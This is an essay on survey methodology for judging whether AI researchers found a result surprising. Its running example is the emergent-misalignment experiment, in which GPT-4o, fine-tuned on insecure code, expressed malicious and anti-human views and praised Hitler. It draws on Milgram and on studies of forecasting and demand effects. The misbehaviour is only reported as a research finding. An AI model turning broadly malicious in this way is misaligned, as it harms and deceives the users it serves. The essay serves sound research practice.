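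A random sample of 30 would also miss the true figure, but typically by less. Meng shows that under simple random sampling ρ averages zero and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For a population of 500, that typical size is about 0.045, which gives a sample of 30 a typical error of 9 percentage points. A random sample of about six people would have a typical error of 20 points, matching the convenience sample's error.

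Asking more people doesn't help if the team finds them in the same way. If surprised researchers remain a little over twice as likely to take part, a survey of 60 will still give a figure of about 70%. Its margin of error will be narrower, so readers will have more confidence in a figure that is just as wrong. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and saying one would vote for Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

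Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey alone, because the views of those who didn't take part are missing. Election pollsters can calculate it once the votes are counted. Surveys of AI researchers have no equivalent check, because once the paper is out, hindsight affects everyone who might have answered. Readers can only estimate how much more likely surprised researchers were to take part, and check whether the claim still holds under a plausible estimate. The formula also assumes that respondents report their real opinions, and any misreporting adds further error.

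Shared opinion causes a separate problem. Twenty people who have talked an idea through together don't give twenty independent opinions. A standard formula in survey statistics puts the effective sample size, the number of independent respondents who would be equally informative, at

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of respondents and r measures how alike the opinions of two people in the same group are, from 0 if they are no more alike than two strangers' to 1 if they are identical. For 20 colleagues with r = 0.2, the formula gives 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 20/4.8, or about 4.

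This matters most when respondents agree. If 20 independent researchers all called a result surprising, at most 14% of the field could plausibly disagree, at the 95% confidence level. If the 20 count as only 4 independent respondents, roughly half the field could. Adding people from the same group barely helps. With r = 0.2, 100 colleagues count as 4.8, and no number of them can count as more than 5. Surveying four people from each of five unconnected groups helps much more, because those 20 count as 12.5.

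Nobody seems to have measured r among AI researchers, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The formula also makes a team's survey of its own group look better than it is. It treats the group as a random pick from many, whose shared leanings could fall on either side. A team's colleagues lean towards the team's own view, and that part of the error belongs in ρ.

### Does expertise improve forecasts?

Readers notice when a result surprises experts because they assume experts predict results well. DellaVigna and Pope tested that assumption. They had 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, press two keys alternately for ten minutes, earning a point each time they pressed both. The workers saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions offered a payment per point, others offered a donation to the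 Red Cross, and others included only a comparison with previous scores or a request to try hard.

DellaVigna and Pope gave academic experts the average scores for three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15. Of the 213 experts who finished, 208 forecast all 15. The experiment had ended before the survey began, but DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at the full results until they had the forecasts, so they couldn't have revealed those results to the experts. In the meantime, a research assistant ran a program that checked the data for problems.

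The experts did well as a group. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed by 93 points, on scores that averaged about 1,940. A typical individual missed by 169 points, and 96% of individuals were less accurate than the group's average forecast.

No measure of expertise identified the better forecasters. Associate professors' errors were about 24 points larger than assistant professors', and full professors' were about 16 points larger, but neither gap could be distinguished from zero after the researchers controlled for citations and field. The least-cited experts, roughly a third of the group, were the most accurate. Behavioural economists did no better than psychologists or other economists. Experts who had written a paper on the topic of a particular version forecast that version no better than other experts did, and the data rule out an advantage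 of more than about 9 points. Experience of running studies on Mechanical Turk made no difference.

DellaVigna and Pope gave the same survey to students and to a separate set of online workers. The table shows how each group did. The rank correlation measures how well a group's average forecasts ordered the 15 versions, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Forecasters | Number | Typical individual's error (points) | Error of group average (points) | Rank correlation of group average |
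|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 169 | 93 | 0.83 |
| PhD students in economics | 147 | 168 | 92 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 88 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 101 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 147 | 0.95 |

The PhD students matched the experts. The online workers were much worse at predicting the scores, mainly because they guessed too low across the board, but their average guesses ranked the versions nearly perfectly. Expertise helped people predict how large the scores would be, but not how the versions would rank. Rating how surprising various outcomes would be, as in the emergent misalignment survey, is arguably closer to ranking than to predicting a number. If so, expertise may help with it less than readers expect.

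The experts also wrongly expected the 15 most-cited people among them to be more accurate than the rest, and PhD students to be less accurate. Accuracy on another forecast was a better guide. DellaVigna and Pope used students' error on one version, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the most promising fifth. For the remaining versions, the average forecast of 20 of these students was off by 76 points, compared with 101 for 20 experts. Online workers were no more accurate when each could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

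These findings may not carry over to AI. DellaVigna and Pope warn that pressing keys is an artificial task, and that experts might predict better where institutional or economic detail matters. Vivalt suggests that the online workers had their own expertise from taking part in similar studies. There is little evidence for this, because workers who did the key-pressing task before forecasting were, if anything, less accurate than those who hadn't. She also suggests that AI experts might do better on questions about AI, which is plausible, since someone who has never heard of fine-tuning can't say much about its side effects. But a famous alignment researcher won't necessarily predict an experiment better than a doctoral student who fine-tunes models every week.

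Experts can also forecast poorly as a group. *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022) repeated the key-pressing experiment and asked experts how well its results would hold up under various changes. The results were more stable across demographic groups than the experts had expected, and the experts' forecasts gave the researchers little information. Predicting whether emergent misalignment will appear with a new dataset similarly means predicting whether a result will hold up under a change.

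The most useful finding for a team planning an advance survey is that averaging more than about 20 forecasts adds little accuracy. Averaging five experts cut the error from 169 points to 114, and averaging 20 cut it to 99, but averaging all 208 saved only another 6 points. DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a simple model in which a forecast is the true result plus three kinds of error: one that all forecasters share about that version of the experiment, an individual tendency to guess high or low, and random noise. Averaging removes the noise and evens out individual tendencies, but the shared error stays however many people answer.

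The clearest shared error concerned a version that paid workers one cent per thousand points. The experts expected this payment to achieve little and forecast an average score of 1,657, but the workers scored 1,883. A result that surprises a whole field would look like this, with most forecasters wrong in the same direction. An AI team that surveys 20 colleagues may well find a shared error, but if all 20 come from the same circle, the team can't tell whether the whole field shares it or only that circle does.

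### What secrecy and small fields make unavoidable

A team has good reason to keep a fine-tuning experiment quiet, because a competitor could often run it from the description a forecaster would need. In a comment on Woodruff's post, one reader proposed training a model on crude, silly answers to harmless questions. The reader said anyone could take the idea if the experiment hadn't been done within a week, and later reported that it had worked. The profanity post was published with early results because so many people were working on the subject. Before a paper is out, a team will therefore show its experiment only to people it trusts, who will tend to think as it does.

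The team can loosen this constraint by waiting until the last day or two before release, when a leak would do very little harm. It could then write to a random selection of strangers from a published list. Fewer people would reply in so short a time, but the team would know whom it had asked and how many hadn't replied. It could also have someone outside the team choose the respondents, to reduce the influence of friendship.

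An advantage of small specialist fields is that a team can survey a large share of the people in them. If only 60 people work on a subject and 30 answer, √((1 − f)/f) falls to 1, and a correlation of 0.1 produces an error of 5 percentage points instead of 20. But in a field that small, the respondents are also the team's collaborators, rivals and future referees. They talk to one another, so the first few to see the survey may influence the rest. Each of them can also give an uninformed answer only once. After a specialist reads that a model trained on insecure code might praise Hitler, their prediction about a model trained on bad medical advice is no longer uninformed.

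A team in this position can describe its respondents, but it can't honestly present their answers as the view of "experts" in general. Its abstract could say, "Eleven of the 14 alignment researchers we asked, all of whom we knew, found the result surprising." That is less impressive, but it lets readers judge how much weight to give the answers.

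## Describing the experiment without giving away the result

Respondents to an advance survey know the experiment only through the surveyor's description. If the description leaves out too much, they guess the missing details and predict the result of a different experiment. They can also work out the result from a description that includes too much. Surveyors who already have the result tend to include too much, because they know which details turned out to matter.

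### Three ways to ask about insecure code

A few words can change what respondents predict, as three possible questions about the insecure-code experiment show. One of them hints at the answer:

> Researchers trained GPT-4o to sabotage its users by slipping security holes into their code. They then asked it what it thought of humanity and which historical figures it admired. How likely is it that the model expressed malicious views?

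"Sabotage" and "slipping" attribute a bad motive to the assistant, although the training examples contained only requests and code. Betley and his co-authors think the model probably inferred such a motive from the examples, so this wording gives respondents an inference they would otherwise have to make themselves. Respondents can also learn where the model misbehaved from the questions about humanity and historical figures, and how it misbehaved from the last sentence. These hints would make the result look less surprising than it was.

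Another version is too vague:

> Researchers fine-tuned a language model on flawed code and then tested it. What do you think they found?

Most respondents would probably say that the model wrote worse code. Almost nobody would mention Nazis, so the team could report that no expert had predicted its result. But the question gives respondents no reason to think about anything except code, and it omits whether the users had asked for flawed code. If a respondent assumed that they had and predicted no change in general behaviour, the answer would be mostly right about that experiment, but the team would count it as wrong, and the result would look more surprising than it was.

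A more neutral version is longer:

> Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short conversations. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security vulnerability but didn't mention the vulnerability. Ten randomly chosen conversations are attached. The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on coding tasks, factual questions, harmful requests and open-ended questions about everyday subjects. What differences, if any, do you expect on each kind of test, and how often would they appear?

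This version describes the training examples in neutral terms and lets respondents see some. It mentions the open-ended questions only among other tests, and it leaves open the possibility of no difference. The drawback is that someone has to sort the written answers, preferably someone who doesn't know the result.

Even this wording gives respondents a hint, because they may wonder why a model trained on code was asked about everyday subjects. But if the surveyor left out the everyday questions, respondents would be predicting an experiment that could not have produced the result.

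The surveyor can check how much the wording gives away by describing the team's secure-code model to some randomly chosen respondents. Their survey would be identical except that the assistant's code had no vulnerability. If respondents predict misalignment about as often for secure code as for insecure code, they are reacting to something in the survey other than the insecure code.

### Milgram's predictors

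A famous failure to predict an experiment's result comes from psychology. In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram of Yale University recruited people for what he said was a study of memory. Each participant tested a man in another room on word pairs and was told to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat told him to continue, using up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

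Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, first reported a version in which the man supposedly receiving the shocks pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent. Fourteen Yale psychology seniors read a detailed description of the experiment and predicted how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average, they thought 1.2% would go to 450 volts, and no estimate was higher than 3%. Milgram also asked colleagues informally, and they generally thought that few people, if any, would go beyond the switches marked "Very Strong Shock", which ended at 240 volts. All 40 participants went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450.

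Milgram then asked psychiatrists, college sophomores, middle-class adults, and graduate students and faculty in the behavioural sciences to predict how participants would behave. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that they all predicted almost everyone would refuse. The psychiatrists thought most people would stop at 150 volts, when the man first demanded to be let out. They expected 4% to reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand to reach 450. In the version with audible protests, 25 of 40 participants reached 450 volts.

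*The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) quotes a letter in which Milgram wrote that the 40 psychiatrists had been very certain of their predictions and wrong "by a factor of 500". That factor is correct, since their average prediction was 0.125% and the result was 62.5%. But it makes them look far worse than the students, who were wrong by a factor of about 54. In percentage points, the errors were nearly the same, at 62 for the psychiatrists and 64 for the students.

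Milgram emphasized how surprising his results were. One of his former students told Blass that Milgram became furious if anyone suggested that common sense could have predicted them.

### What the predictors weren't told

The psychologist Don Mixon argued that the people making predictions and the participants were responding to different situations. The participants had a calm scientist beside them who assured them, if they asked, that the shocks might be painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. A person who reads about a switch marked "Danger: Severe Shock" may picture something much more dangerous.

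Orne and Holland (1968) had already raised a related objection in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, arguing that the experimenter's calm was itself a strong sign that nobody was being hurt. They compared the experiment to a magic show in which one volunteer lies in a guillotine and another releases the blade. The second volunteer may laugh nervously but goes ahead, knowing everything will be all right. A written description of the experiment can easily convey the apparent danger without the experimenter's reassuring calm.

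In 1971, Mixon read people the Method section of Milgram's 1963 paper and asked how 100 American men would behave. According to Blass, the women predicted on average that 34% would obey to the end, and the men predicted 44%. These forecasts were still too low, but they were much closer to the actual 65% than the 1.2% Milgram got from Yale students. Kaufmann and Kooman gave respondents descriptions based on Milgram's procedure, and 27% expected the participant to continue to 450 volts. Guimond and colleagues showed Canadian officer candidates a short video of the experiment without its outcome, and 24% predicted full obedience by other Canadians.

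Mixon then restaged the experiment in two ways. In one, described by Geller (1975) in *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, people acted the participant's part, knowing the shocks were imaginary, while Mixon read the lines of both the experimenter and the victim. In the version closest to Milgram's, six of the ten actors continued to the end. That resembles Milgram's result, but with ten people, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. Across the versions, obedience ranged from 40%, among graduate students who knew Milgram's work, to 100%, among women with a female experimenter.

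In the other kind of restaging, Mixon described the experiment only as far as the 300-volt shock and asked people to imagine what happened next. Predicted obedience ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on how he worded the description. It was lowest when the description made clear that the victim was in danger, and highest when it played down any sign of harm. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* (Russell, 2014) describes one version in which the experimenter announced that "The learner's health is irrelevant", and predictions of full obedience fell sharply.

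This range is less damaging to Milgram than it seems, because some of Mixon's changes altered the experiment as well as its description. Real participants might also have disobeyed a scientist who said the victim's health was irrelevant. According to Russell, Mixon himself noted that everyone disobeyed in the three of Milgram's variations where it was clearest that the victim would be hurt. Mixon's respondents were therefore reacting to details that probably mattered to real participants too. Their answers don't show that a fair description of Milgram's original experiment would have led people to predict 65%.

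Geller doubted the acted restagings for another reason. Mixon's actors faced a paper shock generator and heard the experimenter read out the victim's screams, so no one could know whether they were responding to the same cues as Milgram's participants. Geller thought the design might have helped the actors predict what people would do rather than behave as they themselves would have. Geller wasn't a neutral judge, since Milgram chaired his dissertation committee and lent him the original apparatus, but his objection is sound.

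Many of Milgram's participants also seem to have thought the danger was real. On average, they rated the pain of the last shocks 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Russell points out that some secretly stressed the right answers to help the victim, which makes little sense if they thought the shocks were fake. One participant said he didn't believe the man was being shocked but refused to continue because he couldn't take the chance. Milgram also reported that people who watched through one-way mirrors consistently underestimated how far participants would go, even though they could see how calm the experimenter was.

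An experiment by Bierbrauer is hard to reconcile with either account. His respondents watched or took part in a re-enactment that ended in complete obedience, and still predicted on average that between 11% and 12% of people would obey fully. Blass points out that Bierbrauer had described the shocks as "potentially dangerous", which Milgram's experimenter never did. That may have lowered the predictions, but the wording seems unlikely to explain such low numbers from respondents who had just seen someone obey.

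The Method section that Mixon used may also have given away part of the answer. Milgram wrote it after he knew how people had behaved. In it, he lists the experimenter's phrases in order and explains that the experimenter used as many as he needed "to bring the subject into line". A reader might reasonably conclude that the phrases often worked. Mixon's respondents may therefore have predicted more obedience because they understood the experiment better, because the text hinted at the result, or both, and we can't tell which from the figures.

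A weaker form of Milgram's claim holds. People underestimated obedience under nearly every description of the experiment, but the size of their error depended heavily on which description they had read, and the factor of 500 applies only to one group that read one description.

A short description of a fine-tuning experiment is most likely to leave out important details of the training data. "Insecure code" might make one respondent think of obvious malware and another think of a forgotten check on user input. Attaching real examples removes much of that ambiguity. The test questions are harder to share, because a question about inviting historical figures to dinner can suggest the result. A surveyor could show a few of the preregistered questions, chosen at random, since the team didn't select those questions for producing striking answers.

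### Testing units, examples and sliders

Respondents may also react to how a survey asks for an answer. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, tested this with 106 people, mostly academics, doctoral students and other researchers, who made 772 forecasts about three field experiments whose results nobody yet knew. One examined whether home visits in Mozambique would lead more households to have someone tested for HIV. Another studied training for teachers of an entrepreneurship course in Rwanda, and the third gave cash, assets and nutritional help to poor households in Burkina Faso.

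The researchers and the team running each experiment wrote a short description of it, which respondents could reopen while answering. The researchers then randomly varied four features of the survey. To compare forecasts across experiments, they expressed the forecasts in standard deviations, which measure an effect against the normal variation between people. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the feature made no difference.

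| Feature | Versions | Average forecasts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size in a worked example | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Units | Raw units or standard deviations | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Response format | Typed number or slider | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Range of the slider | ±0.5 or ±1.0 | 0.12 and 0.21 | Below 0.005 |

Only the slider's range mattered. Doubling it raised the average forecast by about three-quarters. The wide slider raised forecasts across the whole distribution, and only one respondent who used the narrow slider chose its maximum, so the narrow slider hadn't simply cut off high answers. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that respondents either treated the range as information about plausible effects or used it as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjusted too little.

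The slider average of 0.17 hides this effect because it combines low answers from narrow sliders with high answers from wide ones, which makes sliders appear to match typed numbers. If the researchers had used only wide sliders, they might have concluded that sliders raise forecasts.

An AI team might ask how often the model trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers. A slider from 0% to 10% suggests a rare fault, while one from 0% to 100% suggests that the model might misbehave most of the time. The true figure was about 20% or 6%, depending on the set of questions, so the choice of slider could make respondents look too complacent or too alarmed. Asking them to type a number avoids this problem, but typed forecasts varied more than slider forecasts in the 2020 experiment.

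The other three findings are reassuring but don't establish that these features never matter. The test of worked examples, for instance, could have missed a real difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, nearly a third of the average forecast. Its examples also differed only in size, whereas an AI survey that explained its format with "for example, the model might become hostile" would name a kind of result. The 2020 experiment didn't test whether doing so biases forecasts.

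### Choosing decoy outcomes

A survey can hide the real result among decoy outcomes, as the emergent misalignment survey presumably did. The choice of decoys affects how surprising the real result seems.

Suppose the list includes "the model praises Hitler" alongside dull decoys, such as slightly lower scores on coding tests, shorter answers and more frequent apologies. The real result is by far the strangest entry, so respondents who want to use the whole scale will give it the top rating. It is also easier to identify as the real result, because nobody would survey researchers about how often a model apologises.

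Lurid decoys make the same result look more ordinary. The list might include a model that claims to be a dead relative of the user, one that confesses to murder in every answer, and one that begs the user to switch it off. Next to these, praise for Hitler may seem like a familiar chatbot failure, especially to respondents who remember earlier chatbots that produced racist text.

Psychologists have found this kind of contrast in other ratings. Parducci (1968), in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments*, asked students to rate how wicked various acts were. The students judged the same acts more harshly when the other acts on the list were mild than when they were nasty. Ratings of surprise probably behave similarly, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI results.

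A team that wants to report surprise could therefore get it by choosing dull decoys, without writing anything misleading. A team could also choose dull decoys by accident. After weeks of looking at results like the Nazi dinner parties, researchers may struggle to invent anything equally strange, and may fill the list with the minor side effects they had expected themselves.

The team could get better decoys by asking a few outsiders who don't know the result an open question about the experiment. Their predictions would form the list, with the real result added if none of them had mentioned it. The decoys would then be outcomes that informed people find plausible. This method is also biased, because an outcome that somebody predicted will usually seem less surprising than one that nobody did. Adding real results from other fine-tuning experiments, including some that astonished people at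 the time, would give respondents a fairer range.

The number of real results on the list also matters. If five of 20 entries are real and all five involve malice, while the 15 decoys have nothing in common, respondents may notice the pattern. The surveyor can prevent this by giving the decoys themes too, such as several about religious behaviour and several about excessive caution. Alternatively, the surveyor can show each respondent only one real result, chosen at random.

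Whatever the team chooses, it should publish the whole list with each entry's average rating, so that readers can judge the contrast themselves.

### How the list changes probabilities

If respondents give probabilities instead of ratings, the way the surveyor describes and divides the outcomes can change their answers even when every description is accurate.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that different descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory, a person who compares hypothesis A with its alternative B arrives at the probability

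P = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support for a description, measures how strong the evidence for it seems. Spelling out the ways an event could happen tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it an average probability of 58%. Others judged its parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. The parts add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths as the single category.

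The same thing could happen in an AI survey. Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent's support is 1 for "the model misbehaves on questions unrelated to code" and 9 for "it does not", so the respondent gives misbehaviour a probability of 10%. If the surveyor adds "for example by praising dictators, threatening users or giving dangerous advice", support for misbehaviour might rise to 3. The probability would then be 3/12, or 25%, even though the respondent has learned nothing about the experiment. A team that wanted its result to look surprising would therefore do better with the shorter description.

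The number of categories also affects people's estimates. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. One group's diagram had six named categories, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". A second group's diagram left out three of the named categories. The first group assigned a combined 47% to those three categories and "all other problems", so the second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems". It assigned only 14%. Most of the missing categories' probability went to the named categories still on the diagram, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics also largely failed to account for the missing categories.

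Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the surveyor partitions, or divides, the possibilities. They suggest that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. A simple version of the idea is

reported probability = w/n + (1 − w) × b

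where n is the number of categories, b is what the person would say without the influence of the list, and w is the weight given to equal shares. Take a respondent whose own estimate for misalignment is 5% and whose w is 0.3. If the only options are "misaligned" and "not misaligned", the respondent reports 0.15 + 0.035, or 18.5%. If the surveyor divides "not misaligned" into nine kinds of ordinary behaviour, making ten categories in all, the reported figure falls to 0.03 + 0.035, or 6.5%. The team could then write that experts had considered its result very unlikely.

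A surveyor can test whether the way a list of outcomes is divided affects predictions by dividing it differently for different respondents and comparing the totals for misbehaviour. The effect applies most clearly when answers must add up to 100%. Surprise ratings have no fixed total, so they should depend less on the number of entries than on the contrast with neighbouring entries.

### Surprise at Hitler and surprise at misbehaviour

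Evans said the mention of Hitler and the anti-human statements especially surprised respondents. But people can expect some kind of misbehaviour while finding each particular kind unlikely.

A respondent might believe that a fine-tuned model could show any of 20 strange behaviours, each with an independent 5% chance. The chance that none appears would then be 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one appears would be about 64%. The respondent would honestly call each behaviour very surprising, but would bet on seeing at least one. Whichever one appeared, the team could report that it had surprised the respondent.

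Real misbehaviours are unlikely to be independent, because a change that makes a model praise Hitler may also make it threaten humanity. Another respondent might think there is a 10% chance that training on insecure code gives a model a generally bad character. If it does, each of the 20 behaviours has a 50% chance of appearing; otherwise, none will. This respondent also gives each behaviour a 5% chance, but gives only about a 10% chance to seeing at least one. Emergent misalignment would surprise this person far more than the previous one, even though both would give the same answer for every behaviour on the list.

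A specific outcome also depends on several uncertain steps. For a model to name Hitler as a dinner guest, it has to be misaligned, the team has to ask about dinner guests, and the model has to express its misalignment by choosing Nazis. A researcher might put the chance of broad misalignment at 40% and the chance that it would then show up in this way at 10%, which gives the outcome a probability of 4%. If the team reported only the 4%, readers would think the researcher had dismissed broad misalignment, when in fact the researcher took it very seriously.

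Teams also choose their examples from thousands of answers, and they usually list the most bizarre. Respondents may not realise how many answers the team looked through. "The model praises Hitler" could mean that it did so once in 10,000 answers or in a fifth of them. Each entry should therefore include how often the behaviour occurred, and the decoys should include frequencies too.

Surprise at a mention of Hitler is therefore weak evidence of surprise at broad misbehaviour. But the specific outcome does help to distinguish malice from carelessness, because someone who expected the model to become careless would predict bad advice and factual errors, not admiration for Nazis.

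A survey that asks both what respondents expect unprompted and what they think of specific outcomes has to ask in that order. It could begin with an open question, then ask how likely the model is to give harmful or malicious answers to more than, say, 5% of a fixed set of questions unrelated to code, compared with almost none before the training. Only then would it show the list of specific outcomes, without letting respondents go back and change their earlier answers.

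## Respondents who guess why they are being asked

Even when a survey describes an experiment neutrally, being asked about it can suggest to respondents that the result was surprising, because research teams rarely survey colleagues about experiments that went as everyone would have guessed. Respondents who realise this may change their answers, as may those who think they know what the team hopes to hear.

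### Orne's good subjects

Martin Orne described this problem in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). His group wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each with 224 additions to do, took away the volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card instructed volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one, and they still tended to carry on for several hours. Afterwards they said they had taken the task for a test of endurance or something similar.

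These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they fitted Orne's wider view of why people take part in experiments. He argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they try to work out its hypothesis and behave in a way that supports it, mostly without realising it. He called the cues they rely on "demand characteristics", which include rumours about the research, the wording of the invitation, the experimenter's identity and the procedure itself. A researcher who receives an advance survey may have all of these cues, including gossip from the team's office, an email asking for a quick answer before a paper comes out, and the name of a lab known for a certain kind of finding.

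Incidental details can also act as cues. Orne and a colleague had people sit for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group first signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button within reach. Another group of ten had no button and believed they were the controls in a study of sensory deprivation. The group with the button showed more of the effects that psychologists attributed to sensory deprivation on 13 of 14 measures, though only six of the differences were significant, at a lenient 10% level. A confidentiality agreement attached to an advance survey may similarly lead respondents to think that the team has something worth hiding.

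In Orne's account, participants distort a result only if they both guess what the experimenter wants and wish to provide it. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned this into a formula. A participant chooses the action *a* that maximises

v(a) + a × φ × E[h]

Here v(a) is what the participant gets from the action itself, and φ is how much they care about pleasing the researcher. E[h] is their belief about what the researcher wants, ranging from −1 if they are sure the researcher wants a low action to 1 if they are sure the researcher wants a high one. If either φ or E[h] is zero, they act as they would if they weren't trying to please the researcher.

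Respondents who guess why a team is asking for a forecast may change their answer even if they have no wish to please anyone, because the guess is evidence about the result.

### What the invitation reveals

Suppose a respondent reads about the insecure-code experiment and thinks there is a 5% chance that the model turned malicious. The respondent then considers the survey itself. In their view, the team was eight times as likely to send it if the model had turned malicious as if it hadn't. This would be true if the team surveyed colleagues after every striking result but after only one dull result in eight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

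new odds = old odds × P(survey if malicious) / P(survey if not malicious)

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%.

The respondent's reasoning is sound, and 30% may well be the best estimate of the chance that the model turned malicious. But the team wanted to know what the respondent would have expected without the clue, which was 5%. The survey therefore understates how surprising the result was. If all the respondents started at 5% and half of them moved to 30% because of the clue, the average answer would be 17.5%.

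Respondents who already took the outcome seriously can move from below 50% to above it. With the same ratio of 8, a respondent who started at 20% would end at 67%, and the team would count them as having predicted an outcome they had thought unlikely. A reader can't recover the original estimate without knowing the ratio. A reported 30% could come from an original 5% with a ratio of 8, from 12.5% with a ratio of 3, or from about 2% with a ratio of 20.

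Adding decoy outcomes to a survey makes it harder for respondents to tell which strange outcome occurred, but being asked still makes them think it more likely that one did. Suppose a respondent thinks at most one of five strange outcomes could have occurred, and gives each a 2% chance. If the respondent believes the team is eight times as likely to send a survey after a strange outcome as after an ordinary one, receiving the survey raises their combined probability from 10% to 47%, and each one's from 2% to 9.4%.

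This guessing should bias surprise ratings less, because respondents imagine learning of an outcome instead of predicting it. But someone who suspects that a model praised Hitler may already have started thinking of reasons why it would, which would make the result seem less surprising. Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside an outcome they had read about, and a strong suspicion is probably hard to set aside too.

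Guessing why they are being asked can also lower respondents' estimates. If they think a team debunks alarming claims, its survey suggests to them that nothing happened. With a likelihood ratio of 1/4, an initial estimate of 5% falls to 1.3%. If the model did turn malicious, the survey then overstates how surprising that result was.

### Helping the team and looking competent

A friend who knows that the researchers running the survey hope to call their result surprising may help them by giving the alarming outcomes a low probability or the highest surprise rating. The friend can do this without lying, for example by choosing 5 when hesitating between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale.

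Other respondents want to look competent. A senior alignment researcher may not like to admit that a strange result would astonish them, and may rate it as only mildly surprising, which no result can prove wrong. Giving a strange result a high probability is riskier, because someone who confidently predicts that a model will praise Hitler looks foolish if it doesn't. Respondents who care about their reputations therefore have little reason to predict a strange outcome unless they suspect that it happened.

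Orne suspected that participants sometimes overcorrect when the purpose of a study is too obvious. He wrote that they tend to "lean over backwards to be honest" and end up biased in the opposite direction. For example, a friend who notices that the team hopes for astonishment might deliberately show none.

| What the respondent does | Effect on the answer about the real result | Reported surprise |
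|---|---|---|
| Infers that something strange happened | Higher probability | Too low |
| Supplies the surprise the team hopes for | Lower probability or higher surprise rating | Too high |
| Claims foresight | Higher probability or lower surprise rating | Too low |
| Overcorrects for the team's hopes | Higher probability or lower surprise rating | Too low |

Inference from the survey itself should be the main influence on strangers who know the team's reputation and receive an unexpected email asking for the probability of one named outcome. Prizes for accuracy would strengthen it, since respondents who want to win have reason to use every clue. The wish to help should be the main influence when team members ask their friends in person, tell them why they are asking, and want ratings that can't be scored for accuracy. Respondents should be most likely to claim foresight when colleagues will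 see who gave which answer.

Some respondents to the emergent misalignment survey may have guessed that the team had a striking result, though Evans says the team hadn't told them. Guessing would mostly have made the real results seem less surprising, so it can't easily explain the high surprise ratings. If the respondents were friends who knew what the team was hoping for, a wish to help could explain them.

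### How large are demand effects?

The two largest experimental studies of demand effects seem to disagree. In one, De Quidt and colleagues told online participants what the researchers wanted and measured how far the participants complied. The seven experiments, run in 2016 and 2017, had about 19,000 participants, roughly 16,000 of them from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did one of 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a risky project or pressing keys for points. Some read a mild message saying that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would. Others read the same message with "less" in place of "more".

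The average gap between people who read opposite mild messages was 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. A blunter message began "You will do us a favor if you" and then asked for more or less. It produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. When people shared money with a stranger, those asked to give less gave 17% less than those asked to give more if the message was mild, and 42% less if it was blunt.

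The mild and blunt messages changed what participants said the researchers wanted by about the same amount. The blunt one therefore seems to have worked by making people more eager to comply, although the question had only two possible answers and so didn't measure how sure participants were. In another experiment, people did the same task twice, with a blunt message only the second time. About 65% changed their behaviour in the requested direction, 30% didn't change it and 5% changed it in the opposite direction. This is evidence against Orne's idea that people respond in the opposite direction when the purpose is obvious, at least for online workers. People playing for small amounts of real money were no less responsive to the messages than people making hypothetical choices.

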